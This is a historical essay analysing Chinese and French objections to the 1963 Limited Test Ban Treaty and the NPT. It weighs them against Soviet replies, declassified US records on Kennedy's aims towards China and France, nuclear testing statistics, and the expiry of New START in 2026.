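China's proposal was hopeless as a basis for negotiation. Its first steps were hardly smaller than its final goal. The first measure would have removed American and Soviet nuclear weapons from abroad, and a nuclear-free zone that included both countries would have removed them at home. The demand about foreign bases would have forced the United States to give up its bases in Japan and South Korea, while China had no comparable network to give up. The proposal also had no timetable and no provision for inspection, although the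 nuclear powers had just spent five years failing to agree on how to inspect a ban on tests alone. French officials had at least tried to solve the inspection problem by starting with missiles and aircraft, which inspectors could count.

A Hong Kong newspaper soon wrote, in a comment that Taiwan Today reprinted, that China now held the same position in the communist camp as de Gaulle did in the Western one. It said that both had an alternative that was "ostensibly something better", and that sceptics might dismiss China's as camouflage for hostility to the treaty.

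### The bomb that would end bombs

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964. The government published its reasons the same day in the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), which contains the best version of its case.

China first appealed to self-defence, "the inalienable right of every sovereign state". American submarines with nuclear missiles were patrolling the Taiwan Straits, and the United States was stationing others in Japan. China had proposed a complete ban on nuclear weapons, under which it would not have needed a bomb, but the United States had refused. China argued that the LTBT had changed nothing, because the United States had since carried out several dozen underground tests and kept making weapons. China said it was therefore "forced" to develop its own.

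The government then had to explain how one more nuclear power could help abolish nuclear weapons. It blamed the monopoly: "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." It argued that once the countries they threatened also had the bomb, blackmail would be less effective, the weapons would be worth less to their owners, and a ban would become more likely. The same reasoning could justify spending so much on a bomb, even though Mao had called it a paper tiger and the government still insisted that people and not weapons decide wars. A weapon may be of little use for winning a war and still be useful for frightening a country that cannot retaliate.

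The historical evidence was against the prediction. The Soviet Union broke the American monopoly in 1949, and a long arms race followed. If one hostile nuclear power had not persuaded the Americans to disarm, it is not clear why a second and much weaker one would. Almost any threatened government could also make the same argument.

The statement also contains a no-first-use pledge, which says China would use nuclear weapons only if another country had already used them. No one could verify the pledge, and China gave up little by making it when it had tested a single device and its opponent had thousands of weapons. But it was more than the other nuclear powers offered, and France had privately opposed such a pledge in 1961. China has kept the policy for sixty years. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024) still calls for the "complete prohibition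 and thorough destruction" of nuclear weapons, the same phrase China used in 1964.

The government again called for a world summit, and Zhou again wrote to heads of government, as The Press reported in *Appeal by China* (1964). As a first step, China now proposed that the nuclear powers, and countries that might soon join them, promise not to use the weapons against each other or anyone else. This was a much smaller first step than the one proposed in 1963, and far more realistic, because nobody had to dismantle anything.

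But the first step no longer included an end to all tests. In 1963, when China had nothing to test, it had wanted every country to stop at once. On the day of its first test, the government said only that it understood the "good wishes" of countries that wanted testing to end, and that more and more of them saw the monopoly as the greater danger. China went on testing, mostly in the atmosphere. After its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967, it described its tests as "necessary and limited", according to extracts collected by the Society for Anglo-Chinese Understanding. This change in position on testing is some of the best evidence that Beijing adjusted its principles to the state of its programme.

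Chinese officials knew that China could seem to have simply joined the nuclear club it used to attack. Renmin Ribao, the Communist Party's newspaper, promised in an October 1964 editorial that China would not use its bomb as a "membership card". Chen Yi, the foreign minister, said a year later that China was making atom bombs "in order to liquidate them".

### The "thoroughly unequal treaty"

The NPT tested that promise because it offered China a place among the recognized nuclear powers. Beijing attacked the idea of a treaty well before there was an agreed text. When Lyndon Johnson called for a non-proliferation agreement in January 1966, Peking Review's *The Soviet Government Once Again Exposes Itself* (1966) presented the Soviet response as readiness for a new deal with American imperialism.

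China's main attack on the treaty came on 13 June 1968, the day after the UN General Assembly approved it. A Renmin Ribao commentator, translated in Peking Review (1968), called it "something imposed on the non-nuclear states to bind them hand and foot". The commentator objected that the United States and the Soviet Union could go on making nuclear weapons and adding to their bases, and had not even promised not to use the weapons against countries that gave them up. Those countries would lose the right to develop nuclear weapons for self-defence and have to accept restrictions on peaceful nuclear energy. The commentator quoted a Chinese proverb that magistrates may burn down houses while the common people may not light lamps.

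He also called the NPT a "thoroughly unequal treaty", a serious insult in China. "Unequal treaties" is the Chinese name for the agreements that foreign powers forced on the country in the nineteenth century to gain ports, territory and legal privileges. The phrase likened the Soviet Union to the old colonial empires.

Much of this is accurate, including the point that the treaty does not forbid the use of nuclear weapons. The commentator was less fair about peaceful uses, since he mentioned the restrictions but not the promise of help with civil nuclear power. He also left out the treaty's vague duty to negotiate on disarmament. He did not mention that the treaty would recognise China as a nuclear-weapon state, which made China an odd spokesman for countries without nuclear weapons.

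He gave more space to China's own interest. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were offering "nuclear protection" to non-nuclear states that joined the treaty. He thought this would turn those countries into protectorates, and that protecting India and China's other neighbours would help to encircle China. Lawyers in the French foreign ministry had written privately in March that the Security Council resolution behind the offer was aimed at China. They had no reason to repeat Chinese propaganda, which suggests that his concern was more than the paranoia of the Cultural Revolution, then in its third year.

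On 8 July, after Washington and Moscow had announced talks on limiting strategic weapons, the newspaper's commentator went further and accused them of making four "sinister bargains" in ten days of June. He called their policy "nuclear colonialism" and wrote that they had moved closer to a "nuclear military alliance", according to the translation in Peking Review (1968). He thought the Soviets were offering a deal on missiles so that the Americans could concentrate on the war in Vietnam.

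Here China claimed much more than its evidence supported. The two superpowers had a common interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb, and they wrote the NPT accordingly. But they were not allies, and they had argued for years over West Germany and inspection. The French Foreign Ministry also objected to "dual control", but it still saw Washington and Moscow as enemies.

### Collusion and contention

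Six years later Deng Xiaoping offered a better account. China's communist government had taken over the country's UN seat in 1971, and in April 1974 Deng led its delegation to a special session on raw materials and development. *Speech By Chairman of the Delegation of the People's Republic of China* (Deng, 1974) divided the world into three. The United States and the Soviet Union made up the First World, and the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America made up the Third. The other developed countries were in between. Deng said that some of them exploited poor countries, but that they were also bullied by one superpower or the other.

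Deng thought neither superpower could ever be satisfied with sharing the world, because both wanted to dominate it. In his view, their collusion could "only be partial, temporary and relative", while their contention was "all-embracing, permanent and absolute". They might sign agreements on strategic arms, but he saw these as a façade for fiercer competition.

This fits the record of the 1960s much better than a nuclear alliance does. It explains how two governments could co-chair a disarmament committee, keep Articles I and II of the NPT closed to everyone else, and go on building missiles to use against each other. It also explains why Deng could hope to win over some of America's allies, since countries in the middle group had their own reasons to resent a superpower.

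Deng's theory weakens the charge of condominium, because if contention is permanent and agreements are empty, the two powers are not really governing anything together. The theory could be right about strategic arms and wrong about the NPT, which did not require the superpowers to trust each other much. Each had its own reasons for keeping the bomb from other countries, and the treaty placed most of the duties on those countries. Rivals can keep an agreement like this for a long time. Deng did not discuss the NPT in this passage, and most of his speech was about colonialism, oil and the price of raw materials.

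### Tactics and rank

Nine months before China's first nuclear test, Sinha wrote that Beijing's disarmament proposals were "strictly for tactical reasons". He traced them to 1958, when Zhou endorsed a "peace zone" in Asia and Africa without foreign nuclear weapons. By April 1959 the proposed zone covered all of East Asia and the Pacific, and by August 1960 it included the United States. Sinha thought China's real purpose was to keep American missiles out of Japan and South Korea until it had a deterrent, while also pressing the Americans to leave the Pacific and appealing to Asian opinion. He noted that the early appeals did not promise that China would give up developing a bomb, and that Chinese newspapers gave them little publicity at home.

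His best evidence comes from the Chinese Communist Party itself. In a letter to Moscow of 14 June 1963, weeks before the test ban, the party wrote that communists should propose general disarmament to "expose and combat" the imperialists' preparations for war. It thought a combined struggle might force the imperialists into some kind of agreement, but said that treating disarmament as the main road to peace would deceive the people of the world. The party came very close to admitting that the proposals were a weapon against the imperialists. This does not quite prove that the Chinese would have refused a ban if the others had agreed to one, but they had little reason to think anyone would.

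Chen Yi had also supported nuclear tests when he thought they strengthened his side. In September 1961 he welcomed the Soviet decision to resume testing as a step to defend world peace, according to a news agency report, *Talks on Bomb*. Two years later, when the Soviets had stopped sharing nuclear technology, his government denounced a treaty because it permitted tests.

Chen was franker still with some Japanese journalists in October 1963. Sinha quotes him as saying that, apart from the needs of defence, China wanted nuclear weapons because "they are a mark of a first-class power". A Reuters report in The Press, *Bomb for China* (1963), worded the same remarks differently, with Chen saying that China would remain a second- or third-class nation without them. The Soviets had taunted the Chinese for wanting expensive weapons when they did not have enough trousers. Chen replied, "Even if China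 has to go without trousers, it must have modern weapons."

This is hard to reconcile with China's claim that it built bombs only to abolish them, since nuclear weapons cannot confer status once nobody has them. But it does not refute the complaint about monopoly. A government that wants first-class status will resent a treaty that keeps it second-class, and its description of the treaty may still be accurate. China's wish for status also helps explain why the withdrawal of Soviet aid hurt so much, since its closest ally was in effect telling it to be content with somebody else's bomb.

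China's later conduct is a reason to take the proposals a little more seriously than Sinha did. Peking Review (1972) reported that in November 1972 China's foreign minister declared support for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America, one of the four zones in the 1963 plan. This commitment required little of a country with no forces in the region, but the magazine pointed out that the Soviet Union had refused to make it. Together with the no-first-use policy, it suggests that Beijing was willing to accept limits on how and where it might use its weapons, though it was much less willing to accept limits on building them.

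The Chinese foreign ministry's modern account, *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, summarises the July 1963 proposals point by point but leaves out the accusations of fraud and nuclear monopoly and the denunciation of Moscow.

### Paris and Beijing

France and China both argued that the LTBT banned tests its drafters no longer needed and left the drafters' arsenals alone, and that a country should not rely on an ally's bomb. Moscow grouped them together in August 1963, when it accused the Chinese of joining forces with "French extremists".

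France and China objected to US–Soviet control of the nuclear order for different reasons. De Gaulle objected that the two powers ran it without France, and he proposed a meeting of the four countries that had the bomb. The Chinese called the same arrangement imperialism and wanted a summit of every country in the world, which would have been more democratic than a four-power meeting but less likely to produce a treaty.

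France also did not advise other countries to stay out of the NPT. It abstained on the treaty and promised to behave as if it had joined. A report that the CIA (1968) circulated that June predicted that France would not sign but would support non-proliferation. China, by contrast, tried to persuade other countries. Zhou wrote to governments and lobbied visiting Africans, and Beijing published an English pamphlet, *Break the Nuclear Monopoly, Eliminate Nuclear Weapons*, which Peking Review (1965) advertised. Belgian communists who sided with China repeated its case against the Moscow treaty, including the point about the multilateral force, in a text that the Encyclopedia of Anti-Revisionism On-Line preserves.

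The campaign won over few governments. Dozens signed the LTBT within weeks of Zhou's letter, and only four voted against the NPT. Among the four were Albania, China's closest ally, and Tanzania, whose president, Julius Nyerere, arrived in Beijing for a state visit six days after the vote. Nyerere may not have needed persuading, since African governments had their own quarrels with the great powers. The complaint itself had wider appeal. Even in India, which had good reason to dislike a Chinese bomb, the commentator Girilal Jain saw the draft NPT as another sign that the superpowers wanted to keep their near monopoly. Jain wrote in *Russo-American Duopoly. Implications of Non-Proliferation* that the Soviet Union had chosen to wreck its alliance with China rather than help it build nuclear weapons.

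## The case for the treaties, and whether they restrained their authors

Many of the governments that signed the LTBT agreed with much of what France and China had said about it. When a UN committee debated the treaty on 23 October 1963, the Senegalese delegate listed nearly the same gaps as Zhou Enlai had. The treaty allowed underground tests, did not limit making or storing weapons, and did not end the threat of war. He still thought a partial agreement was better than none, according to the UN General Assembly's *Urgent need for suspension of nuclear and thermo-nuclear tests*. Iraq's delegate feared that underground testing would cancel many of the treaty's gains. Indonesia's delegate recalled a Mexican remark that great powers make agreements only when it suits them. All three governments welcomed the treaty, and their delegates wanted France and China to join.

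In their best defence of the treaty, its supporters therefore argued that it did some immediate good and might lead to more, without claiming that it was complete or generous.

### Fallout, forecasts and a first step

Kennedy himself named at least 13 limitations of the treaty, according to Delcoigne's *The Test Ban Treaty*, one of a set of tenth-anniversary articles in the IAEA's bulletin. Kennedy also named four benefits: less tension, less fallout, a slower spread of nuclear weapons and some limit to the arms race.

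The evidence is best on fallout. Before the treaty, nuclear tests had put almost 200 tons of radioactive debris into the atmosphere. One of the most worrying substances in it was strontium-90, which the body stores in bone as if it were calcium. Delcoigne reports that the amount settling on the earth in 1970 was 5 per cent of the amount in 1963. In the same set of articles, Philip Farley, a former deputy director of the American arms control agency, gave a more cautious estimate of a roughly tenfold decline. He added that the estimated dose people received from inhaling strontium-90 had dropped more than 40-fold.

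Some of this fall would have happened anyway, because 1962 had been the busiest year of testing ever and the debris was settling out. But the superpowers would probably have gone back to testing in the air without the treaty. Burr and Montford record that in April 1963 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted an energetic programme "in all environments". In September the Soviet government said that such tests would have resumed that year or very soon after if there had been no treaty. De Gaulle's complaint that the three powers had left everything else as it was may be fair, but it leaves out a large gain for public health.

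Kennedy's forecast about the spread of nuclear weapons is harder to use as evidence. In March 1963 he said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. By the end of 1975 six countries had exploded a nuclear device, and Israel had probably built weapons without admitting it. But Kennedy was describing a danger, and the fact that it didn't happen doesn't show what prevented it. Some of his own advisers doubted that a ban on air tests would stop a determined country, and thought only that it was "worth a try". India confirmed their doubts when it joined the LTBT and then tested underground in 1974, which the treaty allowed. The NPT is more likely to have slowed the spread, since it forbids its non-nuclear members to build a bomb at all.

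In July 1963, many people called the LTBT a "first step". FBIS's *Foreign Radio and Press Reaction to the Moscow Nuclear Test Ban Agreement* (1963), a digest by American government monitors, records the phrase from President Nasser in Cairo and from The Times of London, which called the treaty "only the minimal first step". Several further steps followed. Frank Barnaby, who directed the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and wrote alongside Delcoigne, doubted that governments would have negotiated the NPT without the LTBT. But the three powers had also committed themselves in the treaty to seek an end to all tests, and Barnaby found that they had held no substantial negotiations on underground testing in the ten years since.

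### Moscow answers Beijing

The Soviet government had to defend the treaty to China, an ally that accused it of betrayal. It first replied on 3 August 1963 that the Soviet nuclear shield protected all the socialist countries, "including the CPR" (the Chinese People's Republic), according to the CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963). If that was true, a Chinese bomb would be an expensive duplicate of protection China already had. At an anti-nuclear conference in Hiroshima a few days later, the Soviet delegate claimed that Moscow had once said bluntly that it would use atomic weapons to defend China. The Chinese delegate called this an insult and replied that China could not trust such protection.

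The Soviet government developed the argument in a longer statement on 21 August. It said that even if China strained its economy to make a few bombs, it would be no safer, because the imperialists would aim more of theirs at it. It added that the Soviet Union could not oppose a West German bomb while supplying a Chinese one. Hughes (1963) observed in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, an American intelligence memorandum, that these were largely Washington's own arguments against the spread of nuclear weapons.

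The point about West Germany is sound, because each new nuclear state would have made it harder to refuse the next. The argument about the Soviet shield was much weaker. Moscow wrote that another socialist bomb would add nothing as long as the socialist camp remained united, and Hughes read this as an implied threat to withdraw protection from China. After the Soviet Union broke the 1957 agreement, China had little reason to rely on a promise that seemed to depend on good behaviour.

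China and the Soviet Union hardly disagreed on the main factual question, which was whether the treaty restrained the superpowers. China had complained that the Americans could still test underground and enlarge their stockpile. In its August statement, Moscow replied that the Americans had been free to do so before the treaty too, so "nothing new has occurred in this respect", as The Press reported. It added that the Soviet Union could do the same, in effect confirming that the treaty stopped neither superpower from doing these things.

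The Soviet Government's third long reply, *A Reply to Peking* (21 September 1963), argued that the treaty gave nobody a one-sided advantage, because it imposed "identical obligations on all the parties to it". But the Soviet Union had already carried out more than 160 tests in the air, and China had carried out none. The reply also said that the core of Soviet nuclear power was kinds of weapon that underground tests could not perfect, and in which the Soviet Union led. This presumably meant very large bombs, since in October 1961 the Soviets had exploded a device of 58 megatons, the biggest ever. Moscow was giving up air tests after using them to develop the weapons it valued most. This is close to what the Chinese were saying, and Moscow can hardly have meant to admit it.

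The Soviets had also changed their minds recently. In August 1962 their negotiator, Vasily Kuznetsov, had rejected a similar Western proposal because it "legalized" underground tests and would give the West a military advantage. Beijing reprinted his words. Moscow could only answer that science moves quickly, and that something unacceptable yesterday might be very useful today.

The Soviet Government argued more convincingly when it accused China of inconsistency in return. It pointed out that in 1957 Mao had signed a communist manifesto calling for an immediate end to nuclear tests as a first step towards banning the weapons, and that China had signed a similar statement in 1960. It added that China's plan of July 1963 reused Soviet disarmament proposals that Beijing had until recently called illusions.

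### What the states without weapons wanted

Sir Michael Wright, who had negotiated for Britain in Geneva, recalled in 1973 that the non-nuclear powers all urged a complete ban on nuclear weapons. But he thought they worried less about the American, Soviet or British bomb than about one in the hands of a neighbour or rival. Wright had an interest in saying this, because it made the superpowers' treaties look like a response to demand. Still, if he was right, that worry would explain why so many governments backed a treaty they could see was unfair.

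On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly approved the text of the NPT by 95 votes to 4, with France among the abstainers. The number of countries sponsoring the resolution had risen from 20 to 46 during the seven weeks of debate. Two of the four opponents, Tanzania and Zambia, had just signed an economic agreement with China, according to the French Foreign Ministry's note of July 1968.

But a vote for the resolution did not commit a government to anything. According to the same note, 62 states had signed the treaty by 10 July, and none of them except the three nuclear signatories could have built a bomb quickly. India and Brazil had already come out against it. Italy had co-sponsored the resolution, but both it and Japan now preferred to wait for a conference of non-nuclear states in September. West Germany was holding out for guarantees. The countries that gave up least signed first, and de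 Gaulle had made a similar complaint about the test ban. But that complaint would not have applied to every member of this treaty, because Italy, Japan and West Germany gave up a real option, and all three had joined by 1976.

The non-nuclear states had also used the negotiations to change the treaty. Their main gains were in three areas:

- **Peaceful use.** A late amendment extended the promise of cooperation in Article IV from information to equipment and materials, with a mention of the needs of developing regions. Article V promised them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for instance for digging canals, through an international body.
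- **Disarmament.** The superpowers' drafts of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. By January 1968 it had an article of its own, Article VI. In May the co-chairmen strengthened the preamble with an intention to end the arms race "at the earliest possible date".
- **Review.** After the first review conference, a majority of the parties could call for another every five years.

French officials thought the changes of May 1968 were "more apparent than real", and they were mostly right, because a preamble sets no deadline and peaceful explosions proved to be worth very little. At the 1985 review conference, the parties heard that no state had asked for help with such an explosion in the past five years. The wider promise on peaceful use disappointed many developing countries, which complained at successive conferences that suppliers were holding back equipment.

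The review clause, which was not one of the changes made in May, meant that the nuclear powers had to explain themselves to the other members every few years, which they never found comfortable. The clause did not oblige them to disarm.

### What the superpowers went on doing

De Gaulle and Zhou both predicted that the test ban would leave the superpowers free to carry on. Barnaby's figures, published with Delcoigne's article, let us check this prediction for the ban's first ten years.

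| State | In the air, July 1945 to 4 August 1963 | Underground or underwater, same period | In the air, 5 August 1963 to 1 July 1973 | Underground or underwater, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 193 | 111 | 0 | 261 |
| Soviet Union | 161 | 3 | 0 | 121 |
| United Kingdom | 21 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 4 | 4 | 29 | 9 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 14 | 1 |

The superpowers fully kept their promise to stop testing in the air, where they had carried out 354 tests. But their overall rate of testing rose, from an average of about 26 tests a year between them before the treaty, including the years when they paused, to almost 39 afterwards. This was well below the peak of 1962, when four countries carried out at least 133 tests, but it was hardly restraint. The Americans began a new underground series within a week of the signing. The Soviet programme changed most, from three underground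 or underwater tests in its whole history before the treaty to 121 in a decade afterwards.

Barnaby concluded that the treaty had not visibly slowed the US–Soviet arms race, except by restricting the development of very large bombs, which he thought were of doubtful military use anyway. Burr and Montford think the treaty even helped the superpowers develop their weapons, because it made underground testing routine. Fallout had been the main reason the public cared about tests, and it had now largely gone.

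The United States and the Soviet Union together had nearly twice as many warheads in the mid-1980s as when they signed the test ban in 1963. Declassified American totals were about 28,000 warheads in 1963, 29,500 in 1968 and 23,000 in the mid-1980s. Outside estimates put the Soviet totals at roughly 4,000, 9,000 and 40,000 for the same dates. The American total fell because the armed forces retired older weapons, which neither the LTBT nor the NPT required them to do.

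The number of Soviet missiles grew even faster. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 105 to 120 working intercontinental missile launchers in October 1963, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. By 1972, when the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 built or under construction. Most of this growth happened while Soviet diplomats were helping to write the NPT and persuading other countries to join it.

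SALT was the first real limit on the superpowers' own forces, but a loose one. It capped launchers at about the level each side had reached or planned, and it did not cap the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides added more. A companion treaty limited defences against missiles. Reductions came much later. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads, under counting rules that left some out. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads.

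France and China were therefore right about the superpowers' arsenals for roughly twenty years. Their criticism became wrong, or at least out of date, when the superpowers cut their forces steeply. The superpowers made those cuts through separate agreements and at a time of their own choosing, since neither treaty of the 1960s gave anyone the means to force them.

### Article VI and the end of New START

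The superpowers' critics inside the NPT have argued about this ever since. At the first review conference in 1975, Washington and Moscow offered the SALT agreements as evidence that they were keeping their promise to negotiate under Article VI. According to *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, a summary by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, the conference welcomed the agreements but expressed "serious concern" that the arms race had "continued unabated". In 1980 the members could not agree on a final declaration, mainly because of Article VI. They agreed on one in 1985, but only after the non-aligned states consented not to force a vote on a test moratorium and a nuclear freeze. In 1990 they failed again, especially over a complete test ban.

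These states had accepted the treaty, and their complaint was close to the one France and China had made from outside it. They said the nuclear powers enforced everyone else's obligations and neglected their own. The nuclear powers had their best answer in 1995, when the Cold War was over and they could point to the deep cuts under START. Many non-nuclear states were still dissatisfied because the nuclear powers were improving the weapons they kept. But the great majority supported making the treaty permanent, which suggests again that they valued their neighbours' promises more than they resented the superpowers' delay.

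That answer is no longer available, because New START expired in February 2026. Its expiry left the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on their long-range weapons for the first time in decades, according to Lewis and Stein's introduction to their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), which also mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Russian daily Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). So when the members of the NPT held their 2026 review conference, no treaty in force limited the two largest arsenals. Washington and Moscow could still cite the cuts they had made since the 1980s, but they could not cite a binding promise to keep them.

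It is unclear what either side will do with its new freedom. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, complained that the Americans had confirmed they were ready to put stored warheads back into service and refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons. He conceded that they were not yet talking about directly increasing the number of warheads, according to *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a report on Russian state television's website. Gatilov was assigning blame, so his account of American intentions calls for some caution.

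In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. These statements fall short of Article VI, which requires negotiations.

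## What declassified records show about US and Soviet aims

French and Chinese officials had to judge US and Soviet aims from the treaty texts and the two governments' public actions. Historians can now also read many of the telegrams, memoranda and minutes that American officials wrote at the time. These papers are a better guide to Kennedy's thinking than to Khrushchev's, because most of their information about Moscow comes from what Soviet leaders chose to tell Americans.

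The charge of condominium combines three claims, and a reader can accept one without the others. The mildest is that Washington and Moscow shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons away from other countries. A stronger one is that they wrote the rules together, and the strongest is that they worked together to make other countries obey. How well the evidence supports each claim depends a good deal on whether the target was China, France or West Germany.

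### China and the Harriman mission

On 22 January 1963 Kennedy told his National Security Council that the "primary purpose" of the test ban talks was to "halt or delay the development of an atomic capability by the Chinese Communists". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) quotes the remark from the declassified minutes. Kennedy expected China to be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s, and thought a treaty without China would mean little. He gave several other reasons for a ban in public, and he may have stressed China because he was talking to security officials. But Beijing's suspicion that Washington was aiming the treaty at China's nuclear programme was correct as far as Kennedy was concerned.

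Kennedy also believed, with little evidence, that the Soviets were as keen as he was to use an agreement to put pressure on China. He had raised the Chinese programme with Khrushchev at their Vienna summit in June 1961, without success. *The Monolith Cracking* (Wang, 2020), a thesis on the American response to the Sino-Soviet split, recounts that Khrushchev urged the Americans to leave Taiwan and recognise the communist government. Khrushchev added that in China's place the Soviet Union would probably have attacked the island long ago.

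Harriman was more hopeful. The day after the council meeting, he wrote to Kennedy proposing an understanding with Moscow that would cover Germany as well as China, since the Soviets feared a German bomb as much as the Americans feared a Chinese one. He thought the two powers could together compel China to stop its nuclear program, with a threat of force if necessary. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson 2001), a collection of the documents, also includes a record of the first direct approach to the Soviets. Over lunch in May, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, suggested a "private and serious exchange of views" on China to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin would not discuss it and complained instead about the multilateral force planned for NATO.

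Kennedy tried again once Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate the test ban. On 15 July he told Harriman to stress that even a small Chinese force "could be very dangerous to us all", to sound out Khrushchev on "limiting or preventing Chinese nuclear development", and to find out whether Khrushchev would take action himself or accept American action. Historians disagree about what Kennedy meant by "action". Burr and Richelson interpret it in light of other papers in which his officials considered force, while others doubt he had anything specific in mind.

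Harriman brought up China at his first meeting with Khrushchev, on the afternoon of 15 July. According to his report, *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where the Chinese were, and suggested that Harriman go to Beijing if he could get a visa. Harriman later said he seriously wanted to discuss what would happen when China exploded a bomb. Khrushchev replied that it was not useful to talk about what might happen somewhere. He said that exploding one bomb was very different from producing an arsenal, and that so far only the United States and the Soviet Union had the economic strength for that. When Harriman and his British colleague Hailsham took the Soviet side in the quarrel with Mao, Khrushchev joked that Harriman wanted to get him expelled from the party.

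There was probably some truth in the joke. A Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping had just broken off bitter ideological talks in Moscow, and the quarrel dismayed some Soviet leaders. Burr and Richelson think Khrushchev could not have survived politically if he had talked with the Americans about acting against another socialist country. By the end of Harriman's visit, Khrushchev had gone further, arguing that the country without a bomb always shouts the loudest and that having one would make China "more restrained".

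Khrushchev almost certainly did not want China to have the bomb. The American intelligence analysts who reviewed the question under Hughes that September noted that Soviet diplomats had formally proposed in September 1957 that the nuclear powers should not give their weapons to other states. According to China, Moscow secretly promised it a sample bomb less than a month later. The analysts thought the Soviets might have hoped that an agreement with the West would spare them from keeping that promise. They also recorded Khrushchev's suggestion that the Americans could moderate China by leaving Taiwan, recognising Beijing and letting it into the United Nations before it had nuclear weapons.

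Harriman's 18 July *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* gave Washington a theory of Khrushchev's aims. Harriman thought Khrushchev's main concern was his battle with the Chinese for influence over other communist parties. On this theory, Khrushchev could not get China to join the treaty, so he would persuade as many countries as possible to sign, leaving China alone in refusing something that poorer countries felt strongly about. He thought this also explained why the Soviets cared so much about getting France to join. Harriman's best evidence was a conversation with Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of Pravda, who wanted "all 130 countries" to sign and expected African governments in particular to put pressure on Beijing.

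Harriman called the theory "still too nebulous" to act on, and one editor's remarks are weak evidence for it. Later evidence makes it more convincing. Hughes's analysts concluded that the treaty did not slow the Chinese programme but cast "some onus" on Beijing for pursuing it. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Gromyko, told Kennedy that a non-proliferation agreement would make China's political situation "more difficult and delicate".

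Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to use the treaty against China, Kennedy to prevent a Chinese bomb and Khrushchev mostly to win an argument with Mao. The Chinese were right to think that Moscow was working against them, but they overestimated how far it would cooperate with Washington. In September 1964, with a Chinese test apparently close, President Johnson's advisers ruled out unprovoked American action but still saw possibilities for acting with the Soviets. Bundy met Dobrynin again that month, but Moscow remained unresponsive, and China tested its bomb on 16 October.

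Some historians go further and argue that Kennedy pursued the test ban partly to drive China and the Soviet Union apart. Wang disagrees, finding that the administration wanted to exploit the split but had not set out to widen it, partly because it hoped Moscow still had enough influence in Beijing to restrain China. According to the U.S. Department of State, the head of the American information service asked at a council meeting on 31 July 1963 how to handle the split, and Kennedy approved guidance against trying to make it worse. This guidance supports Wang's view, although the treaty did make the split worse.

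### France and the offer of 25 July

In his talk with Harriman, Khrushchev conceded much of de Gaulle's case against the test ban. He said that both sides had already done enough tests, that they could keep producing nuclear weapons, and that the treaty would not stop the arms race. It would only assure the public that no one would contaminate the air any further, though he thought this would be a "big thing indeed". De Gaulle said much the same at his press conference two weeks later, but did not mention this benefit.

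The record of that meeting also makes one French grievance, France's removal from the list of original parties, look less serious. Hailsham and Harriman objected to naming France, saying that they could not commit it without a French delegate present. Khrushchev agreed that it would be "tactless" to settle the matter without the French. They do not seem to have intended to demote France, even if the removal had that effect.

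The United States was trying to persuade France to sign the treaty. On 14 June, before the Moscow talks began, it told its ambassador in Paris, Charles Bohlen, to assure the French that any agreement would have to "take account of the needs of France". According to the U.S. Department of State, Bohlen gave the French foreign minister, Couve de Murville, his own understanding of this phrase. He said the United States would be prepared to discuss how it might help if signing the treaty slowed France's technical progress on its weapons. Couve de Murville said he found this interesting.

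By late July, Kennedy's officials had drafted a letter to de Gaulle that made the hint more official. This alarmed George Ball, the under secretary of state. His twelve-page secret *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22* first sets out the case for offering France American technology. According to that case, without the technology de Gaulle would keep testing and refuse to sign the treaty, which would give the Soviets an excuse to leave it. It was also unfair, the argument went, to stop the French from perfecting their weapons after helping the British with theirs.

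Ball thought the Soviets wanted the treaty too much to abandon it over a French test. Khrushchev had made it clear, he wrote, that a French bomb "holds no terrors for him (as a German bomb might)". Ball foresaw much more trouble if the United States helped France:

- West Germany would have to accept permanent discrimination while American scientists worked with the French, and he thought the Germans became dangerous when they felt isolated and aggrieved.
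- China would press Moscow for the same kind of help, when one purpose of the treaty was to frustrate China's nuclear ambitions.
- Poorer countries would conclude that white Western nations were willing to share the bomb with each other and with nobody else.
- America's other allies would learn that the best way "to deal with the Anglo-Saxons is to be beastly to them".

Ball also argued that a French nuclear force was bad for the United States because de Gaulle wanted it for occasions when the Americans decided not to use their own weapons, so its main purpose was to let him frustrate American policy. The more delay and expense de Gaulle faced, Ball wrote, the more pressure he would feel to cooperate with the alliance. Ball wanted the delay and expense of staying outside to make France more obedient, which is very close to what French officials suspected. But he was arguing against a letter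 that the president was about to send, so his memorandum is evidence of one faction's hopes, not of the treaty's purpose.

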